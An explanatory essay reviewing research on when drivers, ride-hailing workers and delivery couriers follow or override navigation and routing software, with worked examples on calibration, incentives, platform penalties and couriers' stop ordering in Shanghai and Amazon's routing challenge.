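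The researchers acknowledge that comparing trust with self-confidence by subtracting one rating from the other combines the errors in both. The two groups' scores had already diverged on the second trip, when everyone was still getting accurate reports. Earlier simulator studies produced conflicting results on familiarity with the road network. Bonsall and Parry found that drivers accepted less advice as they learned an invented network, while Allen and colleagues found no effect of knowing a real one.

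Whether a driver should follow an app she disagrees with depends on how often each of them is right. Suppose there are two routes, the app picks the better one 80% of the time, and the driver picks it 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 38 trips in 100. The app is right on 24 of those and she is right on 14, so she should follow the app. In a part of town where she is right 90% of the time, they disagree on 26 trips in 100 and she is right on 18 of those, so she should follow her own judgement there.

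If both drivers always follow their own judgement, the one with better knowledge deviates on 26% of trips and gets 90 good routes. The one who overrates herself deviates on 38% and gets 70, 10 fewer than if she had always followed the app. Yet the two could trust the app equally. To explain the difference, an advisor would need data on how good each driver's judgement was in that part of town.

### Stated trust and actual compliance

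Asking drivers how much they trust an app is easier than recording what they do, but their answers predict their behaviour only moderately well. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg had students steer a simulated ship away from a collision, with an automated aid that recommended turning left or right. The task is quite different from choosing roads, but it provides the two rates needed to assess calibration.

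In the first experiment, 72 students used an aid that was wrong on 4 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. Afterwards, they rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted it to give accurate advice. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so one accounted for about 20% of the variation in the other (0.45 squared). A second experiment, with 56 students, found stronger correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in its two groups, which correspond to about 35% and 45% of the variation.

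People who trusted the aid more tended to comply more. But they rated their trust at the end, and may have based their ratings partly on how often they remembered following the advice. The correlations were also higher than usual. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in reliability also affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence. A survey could therefore find that trust in an app had fallen sharply while drivers were following it almost as often as before.

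Trust ratings are an even poorer guide to whether people follow the right advice. In the first ship experiment, students followed right advice 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the second, where the aid was wrong on 8 of the 32 turns, the rates were 75% and 57%, so students could partly tell when it was wrong. They were about 1.8 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but that ratio would have had to exceed three for them to do better than by always following the aid. If every rejection meant turning the other way, students chose the better turn about 67% of the time in both experiments. If they had always followed the aid, they would have chosen it 87.5% of the time in the first and 75% in the second.

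"Better" here refers to a score that combined safety, efficiency and following the rules for passing other ships. In the second experiment, students who followed the aid's wrong advice passed more than 50 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. Rejecting wrong advice was therefore not always safer, and the scores do not measure collisions avoided.

Pharmer and colleagues consider 72% compliance too low because the aid was 87.5% reliable, and they aim to bring the two figures closer. More compliance would have helped their students. But someone who followed the aid on a random 87.5% of turns would choose the better turn only 78% of the time, so compliance that matches reliability is not evidence of calibrated trust.

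In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. But the numbers displayed were not very informative. They ranged from 75% to 80% on easy trials, where the aid was never wrong, and from 65% to 69% on hard ones, where it was wrong 41% of the time. Students complied on 81% of the easy trials and 64% of the hard ones, so they did respond to the difference in difficulty. A display that showed close to 100% on easy trials and 59% on hard ones would be a fairer test.

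Even when people lower their trust by the right amount, they may not catch the errors. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked recommendations for where to send trucks from software whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. They trusted the less accurate software less, as they should have, but still did worse at checking when the software was imperfect. Participants who reported more experience with route planning and AI algorithms checked less accurately.

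### When drivers follow bad directions

In the calibration example, every bad route counts the same. On real roads, most wrong advice delays drivers by a few minutes, but a little of it is dangerous. A driver in Germany caused an accident by turning round on a motorway because his navigation system had instructed him to. In 2022, Philip Paxson died when he drove off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had collapsed in 2013. His family sued Google in 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge and that people had reported the error to the company.

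We cannot tell from cases like these how often drivers follow dangerous directions, because nobody counts the drivers who saw the danger and turned round. Experiments give some idea of how people come to follow directions that contradict what they know. The students in Li and colleagues' experiment had just learned their routes, yet without feedback they made the wrong turn almost half the time when the GPS was wrong. Real drivers have more to look at than the simulated roads offered, but they may also be tired, in the dark or in a place they have never been. Bonsall and Joint's drivers relied on guidance most in unfamiliar areas, where drivers are also least able to tell when it is wrong.

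A driver can be right to reject advice that is probably correct if following bad advice would be much worse than ignoring good advice. Suppose the app sends her down a flooded lane. Turning back would add 5 minutes, and getting stuck would delay her by three hours. The expected delay from going on is 180 minutes multiplied by the probability of getting stuck, so she should turn back if that probability is above 2.8%. She should therefore turn back even if she is 95% sure that the lane is passable. If the flood could kill her, a much smaller probability is enough to justify turning back.

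If a company saw her turn back and then saw other cars get through, it would record her deviation as unnecessary. Training drivers or designing the app to eliminate such deviations would also discourage the caution that keeps people off broken bridges. This is one reason to measure how much time or danger each decision involved, as well as whether the advice turned out to be right.

A low deviation rate can therefore be a sign that drivers are following wrong advice. If an app is wrong on 20 trips in 100 and its users deviate on only 5, they followed wrong advice on at least 15, even if every deviation was justified. The app may have made drivers less attentive, or they may have no way of recognising its errors. A very low rate is reassuring only when the advice is almost always right and its mistakes do little harm.

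The deviation rate can also fall because dissatisfied drivers stop using the app. Suppose 20 of an app's 100 users deviate on half their trips, and the other 80 on a tenth of theirs. If everyone drives equally often, the overall rate is 18%. When the 20 stop using the app, the rate drops to 10%, although the routes are no better and no one has become more willing to follow them. Joint and Bonsall found a decline in use in Berlin, which would not appear in a count of deviations that covered only trips with the system switched on.

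Companies can check for excessive compliance by looking back at how drivers responded to advice that turned out to be wrong. When a navigation company learns that a road on its map had been closed for a week, it can count how many of the drivers it sent that way turned off before the closure and how many drove up to it. Those who turned off early may have seen a sign, known about the closure, or been going somewhere else. But if nearly everyone drove up to the barrier, users were not catching this kind of error and would probably have kept going if the barrier had been missing.

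## Why taxi and ride-hailing drivers ignore platform advice

A commuter mostly wants to get to work, but a taxi or ride-hailing driver also has to earn a living from the trip. Where she goes also matters to the passenger, who pays for the route, to the platform, which wants cars spread across the city, and to other drivers, who are looking for the same fares. She may therefore reject advice she believes is accurate or follow advice she believes is wrong.

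### Past experience and other drivers

Liu, Tang and colleagues studied drivers on a large Asian platform, using surveys and detailed records of the drivers' work. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation about where to go next if it conflicted with their own experience of the same place at the same time, or if other drivers were doing something else. They copied one another especially when they were uncertain, and did so less if they had more experience or if the algorithm's advice had turned out well.

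The study describes this reluctance as algorithm aversion. Psychologists often use that term for a mistake, such as giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still does better than people. But a driver who refuses advice because of her own experience or what other drivers do may be using evidence sensibly.

A driver drops off a passenger at a railway station at six on a Friday evening. On four of her last five Fridays there, she found a new passenger within ten minutes, but the platform tells her to drive to a stadium. It has records of 500 visits to the station by other drivers, and only 250 of those visits led to a new passenger that quickly. If her visits are like theirs, the combined rate is 254 out of 505, or about 50%, so her five visits should hardly change the estimate. Giving five memorable evenings more weight than 500 records would then be a bias. But if she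 waits at a side exit that few drivers know about, the platform's figures are for a different waiting place, and her five visits may be the better guide.

Even if the forecast is correct, the stadium may not be the better place for the driver, because the platform's advice is meant to benefit the whole system. If she has learned that following it costs her money, she has good reason to follow it less.

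Other drivers' choices are also evidence about which area is better. Suppose a driver has no view of her own, the platform picks the better of two areas 70% of the time, and each of the other drivers guesses right 60% of the time. If three drivers have independently chosen the area the platform didn't recommend, the probability that the platform is right falls to 41%, so it makes sense to join them. If only two chose independently and the third copied, the probability is 51%, and following the platform is still slightly better. The driver can't tell these cases apart, because she sees three drivers choose the same area in both. Liu, Tang and colleagues cite research on informational cascades, in which people copy those before them, so a long line of identical choices may contain very little information.

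Drivers also compete, which makes imitation riskier for them than for diners choosing a busy restaurant. If twelve passengers an hour want a car at the station and eight drivers are already there, a ninth can expect about 1.3 passengers an hour. If six passengers an hour want one at the stadium and two drivers are there, a third can expect two. A driver choosing between them should go to the stadium, even though the station has more passengers and most drivers have gone there. The advantage would disappear if the platform sent everyone to the stadium.

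Experienced drivers copy others less, which suggests that imitation may be a reasonable substitute for knowledge. But they could also copy less because experience has made them more set in their ways. Comparing drivers' earnings would help distinguish these explanations. If drivers who reject advice because of past experience earn at least as much as similar drivers who follow it at the same time and place, they are probably not making a mistake.

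### An app that drivers rarely switched on

In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied a trial in Yokohama of AI Navi, an app that suggests which streets a taxi driver should cruise to find a passenger. Its developer gave it to drivers for free in December 2019, with no reward for using it and no penalty for leaving it off. The data cover 520 drivers and 62,309 cruises, each lasting from one drop-off to the next pick-up. Drivers had the app on during only 3,127 cruises (5.0%), and 319 drivers (61%) never used it.

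Drivers tended to switch the app on when and where passengers were scarce, so average search times don't show whether those 319 lost anything by not using it. Searches lasted 15.6 minutes on average with the app on and 11.7 minutes with it off, but the searches with it on were harder. In the invented example below, the app shortens every search by 5%, yet average search time is much longer with it on.

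| | Busy times | Quiet times | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| App on | 20 searches of 7.6 minutes | 80 searches of 19 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| App off | 80 searches of 8 minutes | 20 searches of 20 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared how quickly the same driver found passengers with the app on and off, adjusting for the city ward, the date and the hour. The app cut search time by about 5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 9%. They ranked drivers' skill by their search times in the previous two months. Search time fell by 7.4% for the least skilled third and 6.1% for the middle third. The estimate for the most skilled third was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a modest gain or loss. The app narrowed the gap between the top and bottom thirds by about 14%.

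After the researchers adjusted for place and time, quiet conditions no longer predicted whether a driver had the app on, which supports the comparison. Some bias could remain because Yokohama's wards average 24 square kilometres. A driver might switch on the app in a quiet corner of a busy ward, which would make the app look less useful than it is. Kanazawa and colleagues also tried a second method, which predicted app use from how unfamiliar the drop-off area was and how often the driver had used the app before. This gave a similar saving of 4.7%.

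These estimates measure the effect of having the app on, whether or not the driver followed it. By the developer's own definition, the more skilled half of drivers followed 64.1% of the suggested routes and the less skilled half followed 62.1%. Adjusting for these rates hardly changed the difference in benefit between skill levels, so Kanazawa and colleagues consider it unlikely that skilled drivers failed to gain because they ignored the advice.

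But those figures measure agreement, not compliance, and skilled drivers may already know the streets that the app recommends. If the app's suggestion matched skilled drivers' default route 50% of the time and less skilled drivers' default route 30% of the time, the formula for separating compliance from agreement gives compliance of 28% and 46%, respectively. The app would then have changed skilled drivers' routes less often, even though both groups followed similar shares of its suggestions.

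Skill also explains little about why drivers left the app off. Less skilled drivers used it on 5.2% of cruises and more skilled drivers on 4.8%. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that less skilled drivers may not have noticed the benefit, which was only about a minute per search.

Search times vary so much that drivers would have had little chance of noticing a 7% reduction. Assuming a standard deviation of ten minutes, a rough estimate from the data, a driver would need about 1,700 searches with the app and 1,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Drivers in the trial averaged 120 searches in the month. A driver's own experience might even make the app seem unhelpful, since she would remember using it mainly on slow evenings. The saving could still be worthwhile, because drivers spent 58% of their working time searching, and cutting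 that by 7% would free about 20 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

When the app helps one driver, it may also hurt others. Kanazawa and colleagues point out that if every taxi used the app, drivers might compete for the same passengers. Passengers would still get a taxi sooner, which might attract more of them, but a small trial cannot show how much of the saving would remain.

### Bonuses, distance and distrust

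Unlike the Yokohama drivers, many ride-hailing drivers pay for their own fuel, so when a platform tells them to drive somewhere with an empty car, they must weigh the cost of the fuel against a fare they may not get. Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, asked 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States what they would do after finishing a trip. They could stay nearby, cruise freely or go to one of two areas marked in the app. In a surge area, drivers earn extra because there are too few cars for the passengers. In a high-demand area, the app predicts many passengers but fares are normal.

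Drivers were more willing to head for a surge area when the bonus was larger and less willing when the drive was longer. Each extra minute of driving offset about 11 cents of bonus, so an area ten minutes further away would have to offer roughly $1.10 more to be equally attractive. It is reasonable for drivers to discount distant bonuses somewhat, because the surge may end before they arrive.

The survey by Ashkrof and colleagues also described a guaranteed bonus for driving to a high-demand area. They report that drivers valued it about 60% more than surge pay, which drivers would receive only if they picked up a passenger. That figure comes from a model that left out drivers' characteristics. In the version that included them, the difference was about 7%, so the survey is weak evidence of how much drivers value a guarantee.

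*i-Rebalance* (2024) describes a similar exercise with 99 drivers for DiDi, a Chinese platform. Researchers recommended an area to each driver and stated the expected income. Drivers accepted more often when the area ranked higher among their preferences and when that income was higher. In both studies, drivers said what they would do with figures they had no reason to doubt, whereas at work they must also decide whether to believe the platform.

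Some drivers distrust the platform's advice. In earlier focus groups with Uber drivers, Ashkrof and colleagues found that some, particularly experienced ones, believed the platform misled them by not showing surge and high-demand areas in real time, because it wanted to move them to a particular place. In the survey, drivers with less than a year's experience and those who had completed more trips that day were more inclined to go to the marked areas. Highly satisfied drivers were more inclined to go to high-demand areas. But experience of finding passengers does not necessarily make drivers reject guidance. Former taxi drivers were less willing than others to cruise freely, and Ashkrof and colleagues suggest that years of searching alone may have made guidance more attractive to them.

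Drivers also have little information to help them test their suspicions. In *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers, analysed more than a million Reddit posts and comments, and found that drivers wanted to know more about promotions, fares, routes and how platforms allocate trips. A European Union directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers the main factors in their automated decisions. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2026.

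Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated what such disclosure might do. Their model of Manhattan had 500 drivers, each controlled by a language model instructed to maximise that driver's net income. The platform offered idle drivers compensation for moving to another zone. Drivers who did not know the platform's rules declined about 80% of these offers, while those who had read the rules declined about 25%.

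That increase in compliance did not raise the platform's profit. Disclosure reduced profit by 3.7% under a reactive policy, which sent cars to places where requests had just gone unserved, and left it unchanged under an anticipatory policy, which used a demand forecast. Under the anticipatory policy, self-interested drivers, who declined some offers, raised their own income, the platform's profit and the share of passengers served by about 10–12% each compared with drivers who accepted every offer, apparently because some of the declined moves would have been bad for everyone.

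The simulation is better evidence about the policies than about how people would respond to them. The simulated drivers had no memory, so they could not come to resent the platform after several wasted trips or learn to exploit the rules together, as real drivers have done by logging off at the same time to trigger surge pricing. A human driver who distrusts the platform might read the same rules and still decline most offers. But the result suggests that some drivers refuse offers because they lack information. If so, a platform could reduce these refusals without improving its forecasts or paying more.

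### Longer routes when the meter is running

A driver with a passenger may have a reason to take a longer route. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) tested this by comparing New York taxis with Uber cars. The researchers matched 95,357 pairs of trips from the first half of 2016 that began on the same street, in the same direction and within 15 minutes of each other, and ended in the same place. Both drivers in a pair faced the same roads and traffic, so the researchers did not have to calculate the best route.

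On short trips within Manhattan, taxis and Uber cars drove almost the same distance. On metered airport trips, the 2018 version of the paper finds that taxis drove 7.4% further than Uber cars, relative to the difference on trips that did not involve an airport. The 2019 version puts the figure at 8%. On trips between Manhattan and JFK Airport, where taxis charged a flat fare of $52, the 2018 version finds a difference of only 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance.

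The fares explain this pattern well. A New York taxi earned $2.50 a mile in normal traffic, so making a ten-mile metered trip 7.4% longer added about $1.85. On a flat-fare trip, the same detour would have earned nothing extra and delayed the next passenger. Taxi drivers also took longer routes when the Uber passenger in the matched pair was from outside the city. The researchers used this as a rough sign that the taxi passenger was also a visitor, and so less likely to notice a detour.

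Taxi drivers mostly worked without satellite navigation, but that cannot easily explain the difference. If they had been worse at finding the way, they should also have taken longer routes to JFK, which is further away than most other destinations. The 2019 version examines trips between Midtown Manhattan and LaGuardia Airport, where toll records show which bridge or tunnel a taxi used. Drivers often chose the bridge with the longest route, and those trips took more time on average than trips on shorter routes at the same time, so drivers were not generally using local knowledge to save passengers time. Drivers with more experience of that journey were more likely to choose the long way.

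The taxi drivers deviated from the routes of matched Uber cars, and most of them had no recommended route to ignore. The comparison therefore provides evidence about incentives but little about trust in software. It also suggests that software that learns from professional drivers could mistake their most profitable detours for local knowledge and recommend them to everyone.

### Ratings and suspensions

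Uber drivers could have made money from detours too. Uber charged $1.75 a mile and 35 cents a minute and kept about a quarter of the fare, so the same extra distance on a ten-mile trip would have earned a driver about $1.50 if it added two minutes. On trips to JFK, Uber charged by distance and taxis did not, so only Uber drivers could gain from a detour. Yet Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi found no sign that Uber drivers took longer routes to the airport than taxi drivers did.

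They attribute this to the platform's supervision. Uber passengers could follow the route on their own phones and rated 73.5% of trips in New York. Uber considered removing drivers whose average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5. It adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, whereas taxi passengers officially complained about only one trip in 6,356. The 2018 version also follows 1,892 taxi drivers who switched to Uber. They took detours as taxi drivers but stopped after the switch, so the difference was not simply that Uber attracted more honest people.

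Even under supervision, Uber drivers took somewhat longer routes on metered airport trips when surge pricing raised the fare per mile. A doubling of fares narrowed the gap between taxis and Uber cars on these trips by about 2.6 percentage points. The analysis does not separate the effects of ratings, easy complaints and a map that both driver and passenger can see. One of its three authors worked for Uber, which also supplied the data.

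A passenger who sees the car leave the recommended route may not know whether the driver is avoiding a jam or inflating the fare. This gives an honest driver who knows a better road a reason to stay on the recommended route, especially if the better road is faster but longer. Passenger ratings can therefore discourage both dishonest detours and useful ones, and compliance would rise in either case.

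Some platforms reportedly punish drivers for deviating. Tajrian (2023), in *De-routing from "The Platform Way"*, describes ride-hailing in Bangladesh, where drivers earn more by completing more trips and so look for the fastest way through traffic. They may choose a longer road because it is clear, or have to avoid construction or streets closed for an official's convoy. Tajrian reports that many drivers were suspended after repeatedly leaving the suggested route, and that platforms did not fully understand why the routes differed. The account gives no numbers, so it is evidence that drivers risk suspension, but not of how often it happens.

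Such a penalty would change what a platform can learn from deviations. A driver might know a faster route on 20 of her 100 trips, saving two minutes on ten of them, five minutes on six and fifteen minutes on four. With no penalty, she would deviate on all 20. If she considered the risk of suspension as bad as losing ten minutes, she would deviate only on the four trips where she saves fifteen.

Her deviation rate falls from 20% to 4%, although the recommended routes are no better and her passengers lose 50 minutes in total. The platform also sees only four of the 20 trips where it could have improved its advice. Each remaining deviation is stronger evidence of a bad route, because the average saving rises from 5.5 minutes to 15. A platform that changed its penalties but kept interpreting deviations the same way would therefore misjudge its accuracy.

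This assumes that drivers understand the penalty and weigh it against the time saved. Tajrian says that new drivers who are less used to digital tools often break platform rules because they struggle to follow them. If the drivers who still deviate are mostly confused about the app, their deviations would be weaker evidence than before. To distinguish them from drivers who know a faster road, a platform could ask drivers why they left the route and promise not to punish honest answers.

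### Overriding to look skilled

Workers may also reject advice to protect their reputations, as Gregory Weitzner argues in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024). In his theoretical model, workers combine an algorithm's forecast with their own information. Only highly skilled workers know more than the algorithm, so only they should ever override it. But if only they do, overriding becomes a sign of skill, which gives less skilled workers a reason to do it too.

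A taxi firm that wants to know which of its drivers are skilled could give unskilled drivers a reason to ignore good advice, because overriding the app would make them look skilled. In a hypothetical firm, half the drivers are skilled. When choosing between two areas, the app picks the better one 70% of the time, skilled drivers 85% and the others 55%, and all these judgements are independent. Skilled drivers disagree with the app 36% of the time and are right to override it when they do. If the others always follow the app, a manager can be certain that any driver who overrides it is skilled, while a driver who follows it has only a 39% chance of being skilled.

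A less skilled driver can therefore improve her reputation by overriding the app whenever she disagrees with it, although she would be right only 34% of the time. Showing her more evidence of the app's accuracy would not help, because she is trying to impress her manager and may already know that the app is better than she is. As more drivers do this, overrides become a less reliable sign of skill, so drivers have less reason to override.

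How much this matters for drivers depends on who is watching and what they admire. A taxi passenger might be impressed by a driver who ignores the map and knows the back streets, but an Uber passenger might suspect a detour. A ride-hailing driver choosing where to wait has no passenger to impress, and the platform can judge her by her earnings. There was no sign of the effect in the Yokohama trial, where less skilled drivers followed about the same share of suggestions as skilled ones, but the drivers had no evident reason to think that anyone would judge them by whether they followed the app.

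Employers could test whether drivers override the app to look skilled by telling a randomly chosen group that managers will see their overrides, and telling the rest that managers will see only how quickly they find passengers. If the first group overrides more often but takes longer to find passengers, wanting to look skilled is a likely cause. Judging drivers by their results would then reduce these overrides while leaving skilled drivers free to use what they know.

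## Whether delivery couriers gain by changing the planned order

A courier may put off a bakery delivery planned for eight until ten because she knows nobody will answer the door before then. She may also put it off because another address is closer, and then have to drive back across town. The firm sees the same change in both cases. Researchers disagree about how to treat such changes. Two studies of delivery records conclude that they waste distance or time, while Amazon and Deutsche Post have tried to build couriers' chosen orders into route planning.

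### Soft-drink deliveries in Mexico and the United States

In *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, Li and Phillips (2018) studied a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company. According to their earlier poster, *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery*, crews received a planned order of stops at the start of each route and no live instructions after that. The company recorded both the planned order and the order driven, so the deviations are from a recommendation the crews actually received, not from a benchmark.

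| | Mexico | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 | 55,525 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Routes that left the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Planned moves not made, on those routes | 61.8% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Extra straight-line distance, on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The 75% is a share of routes, though later papers cite it as a share of deliveries. Crews did not make roughly 42% of planned moves from one stop to the next (0.751 × 0.553). Li and Phillips removed depots and months with no recorded deviations because they thought the records were probably wrong. If some of those crews really had followed every plan, the true rate is a little lower.

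Crews who left the plan usually changed a lot of it. Postponing one stop breaks at most three planned moves, about a fifth of the moves on an average route, but these crews broke more than half. In the United States this added very little distance, possibly because crews drove part of the loop backwards. Reversing a whole loop breaks every planned move if direction counts, but doesn't change the straight-line distance.

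Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations add no economic value. Their evidence is about distance, although the records also included planned and actual times. The planning software minimised distance and travel time, so most other orders would look longer on paper, even if they worked better in practice. On an average American route of 107 kilometres, 1.7% is less than two kilometres, and a crew could easily make up the time by arriving when a shop's loading bay is free. The Mexican figure is harder to dismiss, because 12.1% of an average route there is about nine kilometres.

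The researchers also tried to predict on which routes couriers would deviate from the planned order, using facts such as the number of customers and the postcodes visited. Their best models were right for 71% of routes in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Guessing that couriers would deviate on every American route would have been right about 80% of the time, so the model added only about four percentage points. In Mexico, where guessing that they would never deviate was right 54% of the time, the model added about 17 points. The models did better at predicting how much distance a deviation would add, explaining up to 57% of the variation.

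Postcodes were among the most useful predictors of deviation. This could mean that crews respond to particular roads and customers, but a habit shared by the crews at one depot would produce the same pattern. Crews were also more likely to deviate on routes with more customers. Li and Phillips describe these crews as making worse decisions, though a crew with more stops has more chances to change something.

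### How couriers in Shanghai chose the next stop

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul had far more detail about each choice, but no record of a plan. They used almost 1.5 million deliveries that 1,733 couriers made in Shanghai over six months for Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company. They counted a new route whenever a courier went two hours without a delivery, and kept the 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops because longer ones took too long to solve exactly.

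For each stop, the researchers predicted how long the courier would take to reach and serve every remaining address, then computed the quickest order. If the courier went to the first address in that order, they counted that as agreement. If she went elsewhere, they recomputed the quickest order from her new position.

Couriers agreed with the benchmark on 47% of choices. Agreement was 65% with two parcels left and below 30% with 14 or more. Random choices would agree 50% of the time with two parcels left and 7% of the time with 14, so couriers agreed only 1.3 times as often as chance with two left and about four times as often with 14. Agreement was therefore lower with more parcels left mostly because couriers had more options, which is not a sign that they plan less carefully when they have more to deliver.

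To find out what attracted couriers to a stop, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a multinomial logit model, which gives each remaining stop a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out a tiny effect of whether the stop was to the left or right, the score *V* is

*V* = 0.50*B* + 0.39*E* − 1.27 ln(1 + kilometres) − 0.32 ln(1 + minutes).

*B* is 1 for the benchmark's next stop and 0 for the others. *E* is 1 if the stop is on the outer edge of the area still to be covered. The probability of choosing a stop is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of *e* to the power of each remaining stop's score. The benchmark's next stop is therefore 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical stop (*e* to the power of 0.50), and a stop on the edge is 1.48 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical stop that is not on the edge.

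Suppose a courier has two stops left, one kilometre and two kilometres away, with the same predicted time, and the benchmark picks the further one. The extra kilometre lowers that stop's score by 0.51, which nearly cancels the 0.50 it gains from being the benchmark's choice, so she is about equally likely to choose either. If both stops are instead one kilometre away, but the benchmark's choice has a predicted time of 30 minutes and the other 15, the doubled time lowers its score by 0.21. That is less than the 0.50 gain, so she has a 57% chance of picking the benchmark's choice.

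Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret the weight couriers give to distance as a preference for quick wins, in which they deliver to nearby addresses even when this makes the route as a whole worse. Couriers gave distance even more weight in the evening rush hour and when they had many parcels left, while those who had worked there longer gave it less.

But the predicted times include parking, stairs and waiting at the door as well as driving, because they are based on when couriers delivered each parcel. Measured this way, the median speed was under three kilometres an hour. A courier has to spend the time parking, climbing stairs and waiting whatever order she chooses, so she should mostly ignore it when deciding where to go next. Distance may be a better guide to the time she can change.

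The speed predictions were also rough, explaining about 60% of the variation in log speed on new data. A model with fairly accurate distances and inaccurate times could put most of the weight on distance even if couriers cared only about driving time. Distance clearly predicts couriers' choices better than this estimate of time does, but that is weak evidence that they care more about distance than time.

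### Did the couriers' own order cost them time?

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul next compared whole routes, using two ratios:

- The predicted time for the order the courier drove, divided by the predicted time for the benchmark order. The median was 1.54, so the typical courier's order was 54% longer on paper.
- The actual time for the order driven, divided by the predicted time for that same order. The median was 1.51.

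Only 6.2% of routes matched or beat the benchmark on the first ratio. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that deviations are usually harmful and that couriers do not seem to know more about traffic than the algorithm could predict.

A courier could hardly have done well on the first ratio, because the benchmark is by definition the order with the lowest predicted time. She could beat it only if the predictions changed during the day. If she delivered in a different order because she knew a bridge was closed, she would normally score above 1 even if she finished an hour earlier. The 6.2% therefore does not estimate how often couriers outdo an algorithm on the road.

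Choosing the order with the lowest predicted time also tends to make the benchmark look faster than it is. Suppose two orders would each take 60 minutes, but the software is equally likely to predict 50 or 70 for each, independently. The lower prediction is 50 three times in four, so the average prediction for the chosen order is 55 minutes. The more orders the software compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose time it has underestimated.

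The predictions were especially poor for short moves. When the next address was less than 100 metres away, couriers took a median of 7.3 times as long as predicted, presumably because they spent most of the time at the door. For moves of one to two kilometres, the median ratio of actual to predicted time was almost exactly 1.

On the 14,936 routes without any move under 100 metres, the couriers' orders were a median of 24% longer than the benchmark, compared with 54% across all routes. Part of this drop is because 87% of these routes had few stops, compared with 54% of all routes. But the gap also narrowed among similar routes, from 29% to 19% on shorter routes and from 80% to 52% on longer ones.

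The second ratio cannot show whether couriers had useful local knowledge, because it compares the actual time for the driven order only with the predicted time for that same order. Suppose the software predicts 60 minutes for the benchmark order and 90 for the order a courier chooses, and the courier takes 135. Both ratios are 1.5. If the benchmark order would also have taken 50% longer than predicted, or 90 minutes, she lost 45 minutes by changing it. If half the recipients would have been out when she arrived in the benchmark order, it might have taken 150 minutes, and she saved 15. The data would be the same in both cases, because nobody drove the benchmark order.

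Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul argue that if couriers had changed the order to avoid bad traffic, the routes that looked longer on paper should have taken less time than predicted. They found no such correlation. But a courier who avoids a jam ends up on ordinary roads, where she should take about as long as predicted. The jam would have made the planned order slower than its prediction, but nobody measured how long that order would have taken. Their test could detect couriers who know about unusually fast roads, but it would miss those who know which roads or customers to avoid.

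The researchers also did not know what guidance the couriers saw, so some may have been following Cainiao's own plan. The data lacked details of customers and parcels, so a courier who crossed the city to keep a promised delivery time would appear to have made a bad choice.

The gap is still large enough to suggest that some couriers waste time. On a route with both median ratios, the benchmark order would have had to take 2.3 times its predicted time (1.54 × 1.51) for the courier to have lost no time. That could happen if the order included many short moves, but it seems unlikely on most routes. The worst orders also came mainly from new couriers. Among couriers with 11 days' experience or less, one route in a hundred was more than 8.5 times as long on paper as the benchmark. Among the others, one in a hundred was more than about 4.4 times as long.

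Typical routes hardly differed with experience, though. In both groups, couriers' orders were a median of 54% or 55% longer than the benchmark. Experienced couriers did come closer to the predicted time for the order they drove, going 48% over it compared with 72% for new couriers. They may have learned where to park and which doorbell to ring, which saves time whatever the order of stops.

### Routes copied from experienced drivers

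Amazon assumed the opposite, that experienced drivers know things its software does not take into account. In 2021 it ran a public competition with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which include 6,112 training routes and 3,072 test routes, all driven in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low, using measures related to productivity, customer satisfaction and driver experience. The test routes were all rated high.

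Entrants had to predict the order in which drivers visited the stops. An entry's score measured how far its order was from the driver's, and an exact match scored 0. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the winning method, which scored 0.0248. They also tested what improved the match on 1,107 highly rated training routes, where a random order scored about 0.92.

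| Order of stops | Score |
|---|---|
| Shortest total travel time | 0.070 |
| Shortest, but finishing each of Amazon's zones before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Shortest, with the zones in the order the driver used | 0.005 |

Almost all of the difference between a driver's order and the shortest one came from how the driver moved between zones. Cook and colleagues' program learned rules about the likely order of zones from earlier routes and from patterns in the zones' names. It then searched for a short route that broke few of these rules.

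The drivers' orders took an average of 204 minutes of travel, 12.9% more than the 181 minutes for the shortest orders. As in Shanghai, nobody drove the shortest orders, so this gap doesn't measure time the drivers actually lost.

It is also unclear whether the program learned the drivers' changes to Amazon's routes or Amazon's own planning process, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge. Amazon gave drivers computed routes, which they then adjusted, but it did not release the computed versions. Amazon also drew and named the zones, and drivers often went through them in numerical order, turning at the end of a row and coming back along the next, as one would expect if they were following a plan.

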